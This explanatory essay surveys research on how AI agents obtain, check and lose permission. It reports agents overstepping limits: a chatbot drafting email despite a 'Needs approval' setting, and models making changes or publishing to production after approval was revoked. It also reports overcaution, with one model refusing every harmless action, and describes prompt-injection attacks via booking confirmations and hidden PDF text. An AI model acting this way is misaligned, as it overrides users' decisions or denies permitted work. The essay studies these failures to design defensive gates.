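An agent infers intent partly from context, much of which other people write. *MobileGrail* offers a useful test. A user asks her agent to add a hotel's address to a calendar event, and the agent finds the address in the booking confirmation. The agent may use it because she asked for the address. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward her itinerary to an outside address, following it would disclose information she never asked to share. Similarly, "do what Ella tells you" does not by itself authorise a transfer to Ella's account.

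Outside text may supply a missing detail but not a new operation. Even a detail can be unsafe, because an attacker could falsify an address, for example. *MobileGrail* has the agent keep each value with its source so that later checks can take the source into account.

An attacker can also target the component that predicts permission. Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of the software company Iterate.ai, warns in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* that text hidden in a PDF or a tool's description could change which data an agent treats as necessary. The predictor would then appear to follow the user's preferences while serving the attacker. He offers no measurements, but Wu and colleagues accept that unclear language can mislead their language model. They expect the collaborative part to resist this because it works from fixed labels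 such as "passport documents", although each request must still be given the right label.

Asking the user is only a partial defence. If the planted text convinces the agent that a hotel needs a passport scan, the agent may tell her the scan is required, and many people will agree to send it. A gate with a recorded list of what hotels may receive would not depend on her spotting the trick.

### Narrowing, asking and widening

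Whether an inference is acceptable depends on what the system does with it. The safest use is to narrow an existing permission, because a wrong guess can then withhold an action but never authorise one. *How Agents Ask for Permission* describes ChatGPT mistakenly refusing to send an email that the user had asked for, because the email's text resembled a prompt injection. Such errors can still make a system useless. The predictor in the permission study would have withheld payment details in 87.5 percent of the cases where people had agreed to share them.

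Inference can also help an agent decide when to ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, a system that learns from developers' decisions and feedback when a coding agent should seek their input. This is safe as long as the agent uses inference only to add questions. If Ruth's grant covers a hotel but the agent doubts that she would like it, asking takes only a moment of her time. But an agent widens its own permission if no grant covers the hotel and it skips the question because it is confident she would like it.

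A system can save a user work by guessing what she would permit, while still leaving the decision to her. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can describe access to her July calendar in ordinary words, and a model turns the description into a formal permission that she can edit before it takes effect. Cui and colleagues propose showing each user a batch of actions that she will probably accept, so that she can approve them together. She might approve a long batch without reading it, but she can still remove actions from it.

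Using inference to widen permission is different, and commercial products already do it. The survey's researchers set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for a tool, but it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's explanation is weak evidence of how the software decided, but the log recorded that no approval was required.

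Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional mode in which models decide whether to approve actions. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic built it after finding that users accepted about 93 percent of approval prompts. The models failed to stop 17 percent of 52 selected actions that exceeded the user's request, and an outside test found a miss rate as high as 81 percent. The testers chose difficult cases, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

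People may also accept an inference without agreeing to every use of it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in the small study *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. Participants were generally comfortable with the provider making and using such inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or third-party apps using them.

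A high accuracy figure may not show how much it costs to widen an agent's permissions. Suppose Ruth's agent makes 200 decisions in a month using a predictor that is 95 percent accurate, slightly better than the combined system in the permission study was on its most confident predictions. The predictor makes ten errors. Assume that each error allows something she did not want. Of the 200 decisions, 180 concern harmless actions, such as saving a draft, and 20 concern irreversible ones, such as buying a ticket. A harmless error costs her fifty cents' worth of effort and an irreversible one costs €200.

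If errors are equally likely in every decision, nine of them cost €4.50 in total and the tenth, which is irreversible, costs €200. If the errors are also independent, the chance of getting all 20 irreversible decisions right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so at least one goes wrong in nearly two months out of three.

A predictor may be less accurate for some permissions than for others. In the permission study, the predictor was right every time about fitness goals but only 59.1 percent of the time about payment details. If five of her predictor's ten errors involved irreversible actions, Ruth would lose €1,002.50, even though the predictor would still be 95 percent accurate.

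Asking Ruth about the 20 irreversible actions would remove the large losses and leave the other 180 decisions to the predictor. The agent still needs permission for those 180, but Ruth can give it in advance by telling the agent to save drafts and tentative calendar entries whenever it thinks she would want them. The agent then infers what she would want, but its permission to save comes from her instruction.

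## Checking a permission at the moment the action takes effect

Ruth's approval of a flight must be in force when her agent buys the ticket, and the agent may first have to compare fares, fill in passenger details and wait for the airline's server.

### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this problem *time of check to time of use*. A program checks a fact, then acts on it after it has changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic case. A program with special privileges checks the file that a name refers to. Before the program opens the file, an attacker makes the name point to a different one, and the program opens that instead.

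The gap is much longer for agents than for ordinary programs, because a language model may need several seconds to choose its next step. Jiang and colleagues built web pages that change during those seconds. On one page, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten open-source agents in the test failed on at least one type of change. Some agents click on a position on the screen, so they can click an advertisement that appears there. Agents that select the button itself often avoided that mistake, but they could still buy at the wrong price, because the button stayed the same when the price changed.

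An agent can fail in this way even if it responds in time. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), an agent had to act on a trading signal that reversed after two seconds. It always succeeded when the page paused while it decided. It always failed when the page kept running, even though it met the response deadline and its decision was right for the page it had seen.

The obvious remedy is to check again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues recorded relevant changes to a page while the agent was planning and cancelled the action if there were any. This cut the gap between check and action from seconds to about a tenth of a second. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, judged that 56 of 66 AgentDojo tasks contained a possible gap. In one group of tasks, they combined the checking and acting tool calls so that no model step came between them, which cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07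 seconds. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only these two studies of the problem.

A shorter gap between the check and the action makes failure less likely but does not rule it out, because a browser has no standard way to freeze a page while another program checks it and clicks. The remaining risk depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. *Approved Too Late* (2026) found that, across five simulated systems, between 5.3 and 48.4 percent of decisions on whether to allow an action would have changed after the same delay.

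A change in the outside world can make a permission unsafe to use even though nobody has withdrawn it, as Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) show in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*. One session of a coding agent asked to write to a file and waited for approval. Meanwhile, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the system released the first write, it confirmed the user, the file, the operation and the permission but did not compare versions, so the old write replaced the newer work. This happened in one live run. In separate controlled tests, comparing versions at the last moment blocked all 160 conflicting writes.

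A permission can also be withdrawn while the facts it depends on stay the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release. The release's owner then revokes the only approval, but the release and its destination are unchanged, so a version check passes and the service publishes the software. A gate therefore has to check both the permission and the facts the permission depends on.

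### What has to be true at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*. Before a service makes a lasting change, it must have a complete and current justification for that exact change. The justification can contain five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it has to show | Example from Ruth's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A permission for this exact action is in force | Ruth approved the flight and has not withdrawn her approval |
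| Premise | The facts that the permission relied on are still true | The conference is still in Lisbon |
| Dependency | Everything that had to happen first has happened | Her employer's travel office has finished its review |
| Binding | The request is the one that the permission covers | The order has the approved flight, passenger and fare |
| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrived is still open | Nobody has cancelled the booking task or replaced it with a newer one |

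Details inside the request, such as the fare, belong to the binding, while outside facts, such as the location of the conference, are premises. Every policy must require a grant and a binding but can leave out the other three where they don't matter. Dependency and eligibility matter most when several programs share a job, because one may finish its part after another has cancelled the whole task.

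The evidence usually comes from different systems. An approval service reports whether a grant is in force, the service that stores a record reports its current version, and the program that coordinates the agents reports whether a task is still running. Each signs its own statement. The agent can pass along a reference to this evidence but can't create or alter the evidence itself.

An action may also have more than one justification, for instance if two managers have each approved it. If one of them withdraws, the other's approval may still be enough. The rule is therefore that at least one justification J must satisfy every requirement s:

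∃J ∀s: J satisfies s.

A gate that checks each requirement separately applies a weaker rule:

∀s ∃J: J satisfies s.

Under the weaker rule, each requirement may be met by a different justification, so a gate can allow something that nobody has approved.

### Two approvals for one ticket

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that is trying to change the status of ticket 42. Each edit to the ticket raises its version number. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. After an edit raises it to version 8, a manager gives approval 4 for the new version. That manager later revokes approval 4, but nobody revokes approval 3.

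| | Is the approval in force? | Version it was given for | Is that version current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | Yes |

A gate that checks each requirement separately looks for an approval in force and finds approval 3. It then looks for evidence that matches the current version and finds the version recorded with approval 4. Both statements are genuine and current, so the gate allows the change.

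But no approval in force covers the ticket at version 8. Suppose the agent wants to close the ticket and the edit recorded a new complaint from the customer. The manager who gave approval 3 had not seen the complaint. The manager who gave approval 4 had seen it, but later withdrew the approval.

A gate that requires one complete justification rejects the change because approval 3's version is out of date and approval 4 is no longer in force. To prevent mixing, each signed statement carries its justification's identifier, and the gate rejects any combination with different identifiers. If approval 4 were still in force, the gate would accept it with its own evidence but still reject the mixture.

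Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm this reasoning. If the policy requires a version and the services make honest statements, any justification that passes contains an approval that is in force and was given for the current version. Separate checks do not guarantee this, even when every statement is honest.

This kind of mixing appears only in cases that he constructed, so the example is not evidence that it is common in practice. The Decentralized Identity Foundation describes a simpler mismatch between a permission and a request that occurred in a working system. The system signed the two separately, so an attacker could attach a different request to a valid permission. The fix was to use a single signature over both.

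Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured how many invalid actions a gate allows when it checks only part of the evidence. In some of the 10,302 cases, the experiment changed the action, the permission or related facts after the first check, which left 4,403 actions invalid. A gate that relied on the first check allowed all of these. One that rechecked only the action at the commit point allowed 60.5 percent, and one that rechecked only the permission and its related facts allowed 39.0 percent. Rechecking all of them together stopped every invalid action and blocked none of the 5,899 valid ones. Shu's own program generated the changes, so the results show which checks these changes require but not how often they happen in practice.

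### Reservations between two services

A complete check can still go out of date before the change takes effect. To prevent this, the service has to check and write in one *atomic* step, which nothing else can interrupt. If a single database holds both the approvals and the tickets, it can lock them, check the justification, make the change and release the lock. A revocation that arrives while the lock is held has to wait and applies only to later changes.

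Locking one database does not help if a separate service holds the approvals, because that service can accept a revocation just after confirming that the approval is in force. When Santos-Grueiro tested this arrangement, a program that checked both services just before writing stopped all 15 changes whose approval had already been revoked, but none of the 15 whose approval was revoked right after the check. Checking only the ticket's version stopped none of the 30.

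His solution is a *reservation*, a short-lived pass that works only once. The approval service checks the justification and issues a pass that names the exact change, the ticket's version and an expiry time. The ticket service then verifies the pass, marks it as used and changes the ticket in one atomic step. It rejects the pass if the requested change or the ticket's version doesn't match, or if the pass has already been used.

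A reservation can briefly outlive the approval behind it. Suppose that the approval service issues one at tick 10 of a clock and that it expires at tick 12. If the owner revokes the approval at tick 11, the ticket service still accepts the reservation at tick 12 and refuses it from tick 13. More generally, if τ is the lifetime of the reservation and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the change can happen at most

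τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued the reservation.

Under Santos-Grueiro's definition, the change at tick 12 is authorised because the reservation is itself a grant with its own expiry. The owner may disagree, since she withdrew her approval before the change happened. If a company runs both services, it has received her message even though the ticket service has not. A short delay may be a reasonable tradeoff for using separate services, but the company should tell her how long it is, so that she does not take "revoked" on her screen to mean that the withdrawal has already taken full effect.

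A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but causes more reservations to expire before programs use them. In a test with the services on two cloud machines, sixteen programs at a time tried to change sixteen different records. About 97 percent of the changes succeeded with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and all of them succeeded with 300 milliseconds. On a desktop computer with a slower test program, hardly any succeeded with a 100-millisecond lifetime, because the program typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation. The right lifetime therefore depends on the system.

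Each time all sixteen programs tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservations lasted. The first change raised the version number, which invalidated the other fifteen reservations. This is safe, but it could be a nuisance when several agents work on one document.

The checks added little delay. Santos-Grueiro's gate, CommitGate, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average to approve a request than a simpler program with the same rules. Both programs used reservations, so the comparison does not show how much time reservations add. The whole process, including the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is short compared with the seconds a model may spend planning.

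In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a change to the policy or to relevant facts cancels every outstanding reservation before a later action can use it. This removes the delay only if the component that performs the action receives notice of the change before acting. When approvals and records are in separate services, the services have to coordinate each change, and a lost connection may then block valid actions.

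Reservations can also enforce a limit that several agents share. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two purchasing agents that may together buy one item. If a gate checks each agent separately, both could pass and they could buy two. If one agent first reserves the only permitted purchase, the other can't make it. Ruth's €600 budget needs the same protection if one agent books her flight while another books her hotel, because both could check the balance before either has spent anything.

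Many outside services will not take part in such a scheme. *Matoi* (2026) requires a system that works with such a service either to state how long a revoked permission may remain usable or to avoid reusing the permission automatically. In its trial with GitHub, a site that stores software projects, the system checked permission just before sending a request. GitHub applied the change separately, so a revocation could still arrive between the check and the change.

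Ruth's airline is probably in the same position, since it has no reason to ask her approval service whether she has changed her mind. It could still close part of the gap by accepting orders with a condition, such as "only if the fare is still €240".

### What happened in products and experiments

Santos-Grueiro looked for these failures in security advisories, which are companies' public notices about flaws in their software. He found 17 cases in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 of them, the product executed something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed between the approval and the execution. In the other five, an approval remained usable after a change to something it depended on, such as a script, setting or policy.

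Most of these failures were therefore not caused by a delay, and checking whether the approval was still in force would not have prevented the 12 mismatches. The products needed to compare the action with what the person had approved, or to record and display the approval in enough detail to make that comparison possible. The failures support including the binding in the check more strongly than they support the emphasis on timing.

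The advisories can't show how common the problem is. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, and Santos-Grueiro excluded several other types of flaw and four cases that were open to interpretation. He also assigned the causes himself.

He then tested how models behave when permission disappears during a task. Five models worked through 18 office-style tasks on local services, each with two different changes, for 36 runs per model in each condition. The instructions allowed the agent to change a record only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, he withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent finished the task by making an unauthorised change when no gate was in place.

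| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Anthropic's servers refused some of Fable's requests under a cybersecurity filter, so its figures cover only the runs that they answered.

The first column makes the models look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent had no way to find out about the change from anything it could read, so finishing the task was bound to be unauthorised. The other 14 runs are more informative because the agent could have discovered the change by reading the record again. GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in 8 of these, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

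A notice of the change helped every model. Most of Qwen's remaining failures happened because it sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of the 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked it in 12 runs and Qwen in none. Telling an agent about a change is more reliable than expecting it to ask, but neither protects against a revocation that comes after the agent last looked.

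With a gate at the commit point, no unauthorised change took effect. The experiment's design guaranteed this, because the gate and the program that judged the outcome applied the same rule. The gate also refused none of the valid writes in runs without a change, which is more informative. In some runs with a change, the agent could still legitimately continue, for example by renewing an out-of-date fact. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of 42 such cases and Qwen in 9.

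In another experiment, models received an explicit warning that a required fact was no longer valid and had to decide whether to go ahead. Qwen went ahead in 207 of 215 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 4, but it also refused all 54 harmless actions because it would not proceed without rechecking the facts, which the test did not allow. Those refusals may partly reflect the artificial set-up. Still, a model that decides for itself can wrongly proceed or wrongly refuse, whereas a gate can look up the facts.

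Ordinary tests of agents can miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and added a permission that the customer could revoke. When the customer revoked it just before the first change, Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in all 12 runs, and the official scoring program gave them full credit. Qwen also received credit for one such change. When the models received information about the revocation and stopped, the program gave them no credit.

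The scoring program compares only the final state of the shop's database. The original tasks have no revocable permission, so the program was not built to check for one. But a developer who trains or selects agents by such scores would reward agents that finish the job over agents that respect a withdrawal. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorisation separately from task success.

A similar problem arises in software development. In a further experiment, agents on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, fixed bugs and published the results. They had separate permissions for the production site and for a staging site, where developers try out changes. After an agent had read its approval, its permission for production was revoked. When the only check was whether the files had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. All of this code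 passed its tests, but tests check whether software works, not whether anyone may release it.

When the service also checked the permission, it blocked publishing to production in all 12 runs. The agents published to staging in 11 of them and stopped in the other. The instructions named staging as the alternative, so these runs show that agents can continue the task after a refusal, but they don't show that agents find a permitted alternative on their own. The service also allowed all 12 production releases whose permission was still in force. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs add little evidence.

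Approval prompts in existing tools can leave the same gap. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its action and then carry it out without checking the facts again. In 23 recorded runs in which something changed during that pause, LangChain applied all 28 writes without valid permission. The model could not have stopped them, because it had no turn between the change and the write. In matching runs with CommitGate, no such writes went through.

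### What the guarantee assumes

Santos-Grueiro also proved that every change made under his rule has a valid justification, no matter how the surrounding facts shift between changes. But the proof concerns a mathematical model and depends on several assumptions about the world outside the gate. It does not show that the actual programs match the model or recover correctly after a crash.

The policy must list every fact that an approval depends on, such as the conference being in Lisbon in Ruth's case. Shu's gate stopped every invalid action in the experiment described above, but later let 25 percent of 2,560 attacks from a wider test suite take effect. That suite included conditions the gate did not record, such as where data had come from and which route a request had taken.

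That suite belongs to *CONTINUITY* (2026), whose own gate stopped all the attacks. The paper argues that security controls can each work correctly and still fail together, for instance when one component drops information that the next one needs. But the CONTINUITY gate has omissions too. In Santos-Grueiro's test, it accepted a permission for version 7 of a ticket and allowed a change to the ticket at version 8.

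Shu also tested a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's gate on the CONTINUITY suite and reported that 44.5 percent of the attacks succeeded. Santos-Grueiro objects that this version used a different policy and a different receiving service. His objection is reasonable, but it also means that his gate has no single failure rate, because the rate depends on how well someone writes the policy for each use.

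A policy can also be too strict. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the gate allowed nine harmless actions when it checked only the facts relevant to each, but blocked all nine when it checked whether anything in the service had changed. In another test, the models sent two approved changes to the same ticket together. The first raised the version number, so the gate blocked the second. This may be right if the first change affects the second, but otherwise someone has to approve the second change again for no reason.

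The services that supply the evidence must be trustworthy and accurate. If an approval service uses the same identifier for two justifications, or records that a manager approved version 8 when she saw only version 7, the gate can accept an action that nobody approved. Signatures show who made a statement, but not whether it is true. Santos-Grueiro's tests with separate services did not fully meet this condition, because they took the version from what the agent had observed instead of from the approval record, although the two were the same in those runs.

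Every action must also pass through the check. In the OpenHands experiment, the release service kept the published code outside the agent's reach, so the agent could publish only through that service. In one of the LangChain tests, a write skipped the first check and went straight to the ticket service, which ran its own check and refused the write. This is a good reason to put the final check in the service that holds the data.

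When the gate can't complete a check because another service is down, Fatmi favours refusing the action, as do Zhang and colleagues. The Decentralized Identity Foundation does too, but allows exceptions for cases such as emergency access, where stopping may do more harm than continuing. If the approval service goes down while Ruth's agent is buying a ticket, missing the fare is usually easier to accept than a purchase she has already called off.

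Ruth's agent may send her passport number to five travel sites to get quotes before it buys a ticket. Checking permission only at the purchase would be too late to protect the number, so the agent also needs to check before sending it.

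## How permission goes stale

Suppose Ruth lets her agent use her saved card for the Lisbon trip until 31 May. That permission can go stale long before then, even if she never withdraws it.

| Cause | Example from Ruth's trip | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | She agreed two months ago and has forgotten about it | A clock |
| The task ends | The agent has booked everything but can still charge the card | A signal that the booking is complete |
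| The surroundings change | The organisers move the conference to Porto | A new look at the facts |
| The agent changes | The developer installs a different model overnight | A record of what the agent consisted of when she agreed |

An expiry date ends a permission only on that date. If the task is finished, a fact changes or the agent changes before then, the permission stays in force, although the date limits how long the agent can go on using it. If the agent finishes booking on 3 April, it can still charge Ruth's card for another eight weeks.

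### Expiry dates

As a permission ages, it becomes more likely that circumstances have changed, and the person may forget what she agreed to. Age alone rarely makes a permission wrong. An expiry date is a substitute for noticing these changes, and it can come too late or too early. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an access token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. Expiring mid-task forces a new approval but doesn't re-establish what the permission was for.

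The same work recommends tracking the stage the task has reached, the time of the last policy check and how often the agent has used the permission, as well as the time elapsed. A call that was acceptable as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth. For a one-off action, a one-use limit like the one in Emily's grant ends the permission as soon as the agent has acted.

Few agent designs let permission expire. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that carry information from one session to the next. Only 72 of them, or 17 percent, deal with authority, which the survey defines as whatever permits a stored record to influence an action. That share is low partly because the survey includes many works on memory, where there was little reason to discuss permission. The more telling result is that the works that do deal with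 permission offer ways to grant and check it, but almost none to withdraw it while the agent runs, let it lapse with age or audit whether it was current when the agent acted.

Stale permission matters most for scheduled actions, which an agent carries out when nobody is watching. Ding and colleagues note that an action someone authorised last week may no longer be permitted today. The few tests of such agents measure whether they remember to act, but not whether they still have permission. The survey also cites evidence that people's habits and preferences change at different speeds, so a single expiry period will be too long for some permissions and too short for others.

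### When the task ends

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that approvals in production coding agents can outlast the tasks users gave them for. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a gate that ends a permission once the agent has finished the part of the task that needed it.

In his main example, a coding agent has to add an optional timeout, which limits how long a program waits for a reply. The change starts in `src/api.py` and has to carry over to `src/serialization.py`. Before the agent begins, someone writes a contract that lists the files it needs at the start, the files it may request later, the files it may never touch and the events that end a temporary grant.

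1. The agent starts with access to the API file, its test file and the command that runs those tests.
2. It tries to read some notes about packaging the software. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests access to the serialization file. The contract allows this request, so PORTICO issues temporary passes for reading and editing that file. The request does not itself open the file.
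4. The agent uses the passes to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the passes and removes them from the options it shows the model.
6. The agent tries one of the old passes, and PORTICO refuses it.

The file's name is still in the conversation, but knowing the name doesn't give the agent access. To get a new grant for the file, the agent needs a new event, such as the start of another subtask or a person's approval.

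To determine when a grant ends, PORTICO relies on tests it ran itself, reports from the program that coordinates the work, or an authenticated person. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO records the statement but does not end the grant. An agent that decided when its own grants ended could keep a permission active by never declaring its work finished.

To isolate the effect of cancelling passes, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same passes at the same moments but never cancelled them. In one test, both versions completed all ten runs and stayed within the contract. When the agent tried to read the file again after the subtask had ended, PORTICO blocked it in all ten runs, while the other version allowed it every time. In six other cases, a model was instructed to reuse an old pass, for example to change a file or contact an outside server.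 PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version blocked none.

These results follow from the design, since a gate that never cancels a pass will keep accepting it. The ten runs are more informative about side effects, because ending the grants did not interfere with the work done beforehand.

In a third version, the model could see a broad set of options throughout, but the gate refused old passes when the model tried to use them. This version also stopped all six attempts, so the protection comes from refusing old passes, not from hiding options. Hiding options may prevent some futile requests, but the evidence is mixed. In one set of 20 runs, the gate blocked 67 forbidden requests with the options hidden and 84 with them visible. In a smaller test, it blocked 48 with them hidden and 39 with them visible.

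Agents complete somewhat less work when their permissions are narrow and temporary. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. About 8 percent of the fixed-list runs went outside their contracts, but none of the PORTICO runs did. When the agent could not request anything beyond its narrow starting permissions, it completed only 21 percent of the runs, so temporary grants allowed it to complete most of the runs that would otherwise have been blocked.

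The drawback of ending grants was clearer in a supplementary test with contracts for real software projects. PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version that never cancelled a grant completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended grants too early or offered no way to renew them, and to models that did not ask again. In the main test on real projects, none of the six systems he compared did anything forbidden, so that test shows that temporary grants work with real code, but not that they prevented harm.

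Choosing the event that ends a grant is therefore hard. Passing tests suggest that the work on a file is finished, but they don't prove it. If Ruth's agent lost access to her passport details as soon as it bought the ticket, it would have to ask for them again at check-in.

### When the surroundings change

A check at the commit point can catch a changed fact, such as the conference's move to Porto. A change in the surroundings can also undermine the reasons for trusting the agent with such decisions.

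Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that its owners allowed to trade alone after evaluating it under certain market conditions. A severe disruption then takes the market outside those conditions. The agent, its credentials and the company's policy are the same as before. The test report is still genuine and may be only a week old, but it describes how the agent behaves in a different kind of market. Shajari therefore counts a piece of evidence e at time t only if

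valid(e, t) ∧ applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. An expiry date on the report helps only with validity.

When evidence no longer applies, the system reassesses what the agent may do. It might lower the agent's trading limit, require a person to approve each order or let the agent only make recommendations. Whenever the agent's permissions change, the system raises a version number. Suppose it approves an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. The disruption then lowers the trading limit, which raises the number to 42. The component that submits orders rejects the queued order because it has the old number, and the order must go through the whole approval process again. Because the number never goes down, the old approval stays invalid even if the market calms and the agent's former limit is restored.

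Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, and the system rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. He claims no evidence beyond this field. The method requires someone to state in advance which conditions the evidence assumes, and it needs reliable data about those conditions. If nobody recorded that the tests assumed normal trading volumes, a collapse in volume will not lower the limit.

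### When the agent changes

Ruth gave her permission to a system with a particular model, set of tools and store of memories. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when a grant should survive changes to such a system. They separate three questions:

1. Has the agent or its task changed in a way that matters to this grant?
2. If the grant is still valid, how much should the agent be allowed to do now?
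3. What may it never do under this grant, however well it performs?

To answer the first question, the grant lists the kinds of change that it can survive. Any other kind suspends it before the agent's next action. The answer to the second is the agent's active authority, Pₜ, which can shrink at any time but can grow only when the agent meets conditions written into the grant. The third is answered by a fixed ceiling, B, which only a new grant from the user can change. Whatever authority the system proposes at time t, the gate allows only the part that lies under the ceiling:

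Pₜ = proposedₜ ∩ B.

Ruth might set a ceiling of €600 in total for travel bookings. The agent could start with permission only to search, and gain permission to buy once she has checked its first itinerary. Her grant might stay valid after a model update from the same company but end if the developer adds a new tool. If the developer then adds a tool for posting on social media, the agent can't book even a €240 flight, which is well under the ceiling.

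Zhang and Zhang describe six overlapping kinds of change that a gate should watch for.

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its instructions | A new model, or a new rule saved in memory | Evaluate the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Its tools | A new credential, or new code behind an old tool | Work out again what the agent can do |
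| Its helpers | A new agent takes over part of the work | Give the helper less authority, for its part only |
| The stage of the task | The agent moves from drafting to sending | Require a separate permission for the new stage |
| The sources that influence it | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Record the source and review it before serious actions |
| The safeguards | Someone weakens the approval rules or the logging | Stop until someone outside the agent approves the change |

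A gate that checks only the agent's list of tools would miss several of these changes. When a coding agent finishes testing and is about to publish, its model and tools are the same as before, but the next step is much harder to undo. A gate that ended the grant after any change would catch them all, but it would also interrupt the agent each time it saved a harmless note.

Whether a new model should end a grant is debatable. Ruth never examined the old model, so she may not care that the developer has replaced it, and she would learn little from a prompt about version numbers. A hospital that tested the old model before letting it schedule patients has a much better reason to end the grant when the model changes. Zhang and Zhang leave this choice to whoever writes the grant and do not require a new approval after every update.

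Their results are proofs. If a gate outside the agent's control checks every action, then

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B,

so no change to the agent can take it past the ceiling. The hardest part to secure in practice is that an action's actual effects never exceed the ones the gate believes it is approving. If a new version of a "save draft" tool also sends a copy to an outside server, the gate approves less than the tool does, and the proof no longer applies.

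A record of good behaviour can't guarantee that an agent is safe to trust with more permission. Suppose a company raises an agent's spending limit after every ten bookings without a complaint, up to €5,000. A compromised agent could make fifty harmless bookings to reach that maximum. If the agent can produce all the evidence itself, the only limit the company can rely on in the worst case is €5,000, even while the current limit is €200. Gradual increases may still reduce ordinary mistakes. For a stronger guarantee, the company has to require something the agent can't produce, such as an outside audit or a person's signature.

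Authority also tends to build up, because nothing prompts a system to remove what the agent has earned. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any authority that the agent has not used within a set number of steps or since the last stage of the task. This reduces how much authority the agent usually holds, but not how much it could hold in the worst case, since it can earn the authority again in the same way. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often real agents change in these ways, how many harmless changes would suspend a grant or how often users would have to give approval again.

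### What agents remember about permission

An agent's memory can change what it does even when its model and tools stay the same. Long-running agents save space by having a model rewrite past conversations as short notes. A similar process removed Summer Yue's instruction not to delete anything. Such rewriting can also make it look as if someone gave permission when nobody did.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can lose track of what it is permitted to do when its memory doesn't record who said something. If Ruth tells her agent that she lives in Seattle, it may reasonably update her address on a travel site. It should not do so if the information comes from a stranger's email. But both may leave the same note, "The user lives in Seattle", and even if that is true, the agent can't tell from the note whether it may act on it.

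To measure this, Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same statement came once from the user and once from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a third party's report or the agent's own suggestion. They tested seven ways of writing memory notes with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a statement more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided this only because it saved none of the unauthorised statements.

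The figure of 48 includes every combination that failed at least once, so it is a poor measure of how often notes fail. On average, the systems gave too much authority to 17.8 percent of the unauthorised statements, kept 8.2 percent with their limits intact and left out the other 74 percent. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from leaving statements out, and about two-thirds of the statements they kept gained authority they should not have had.

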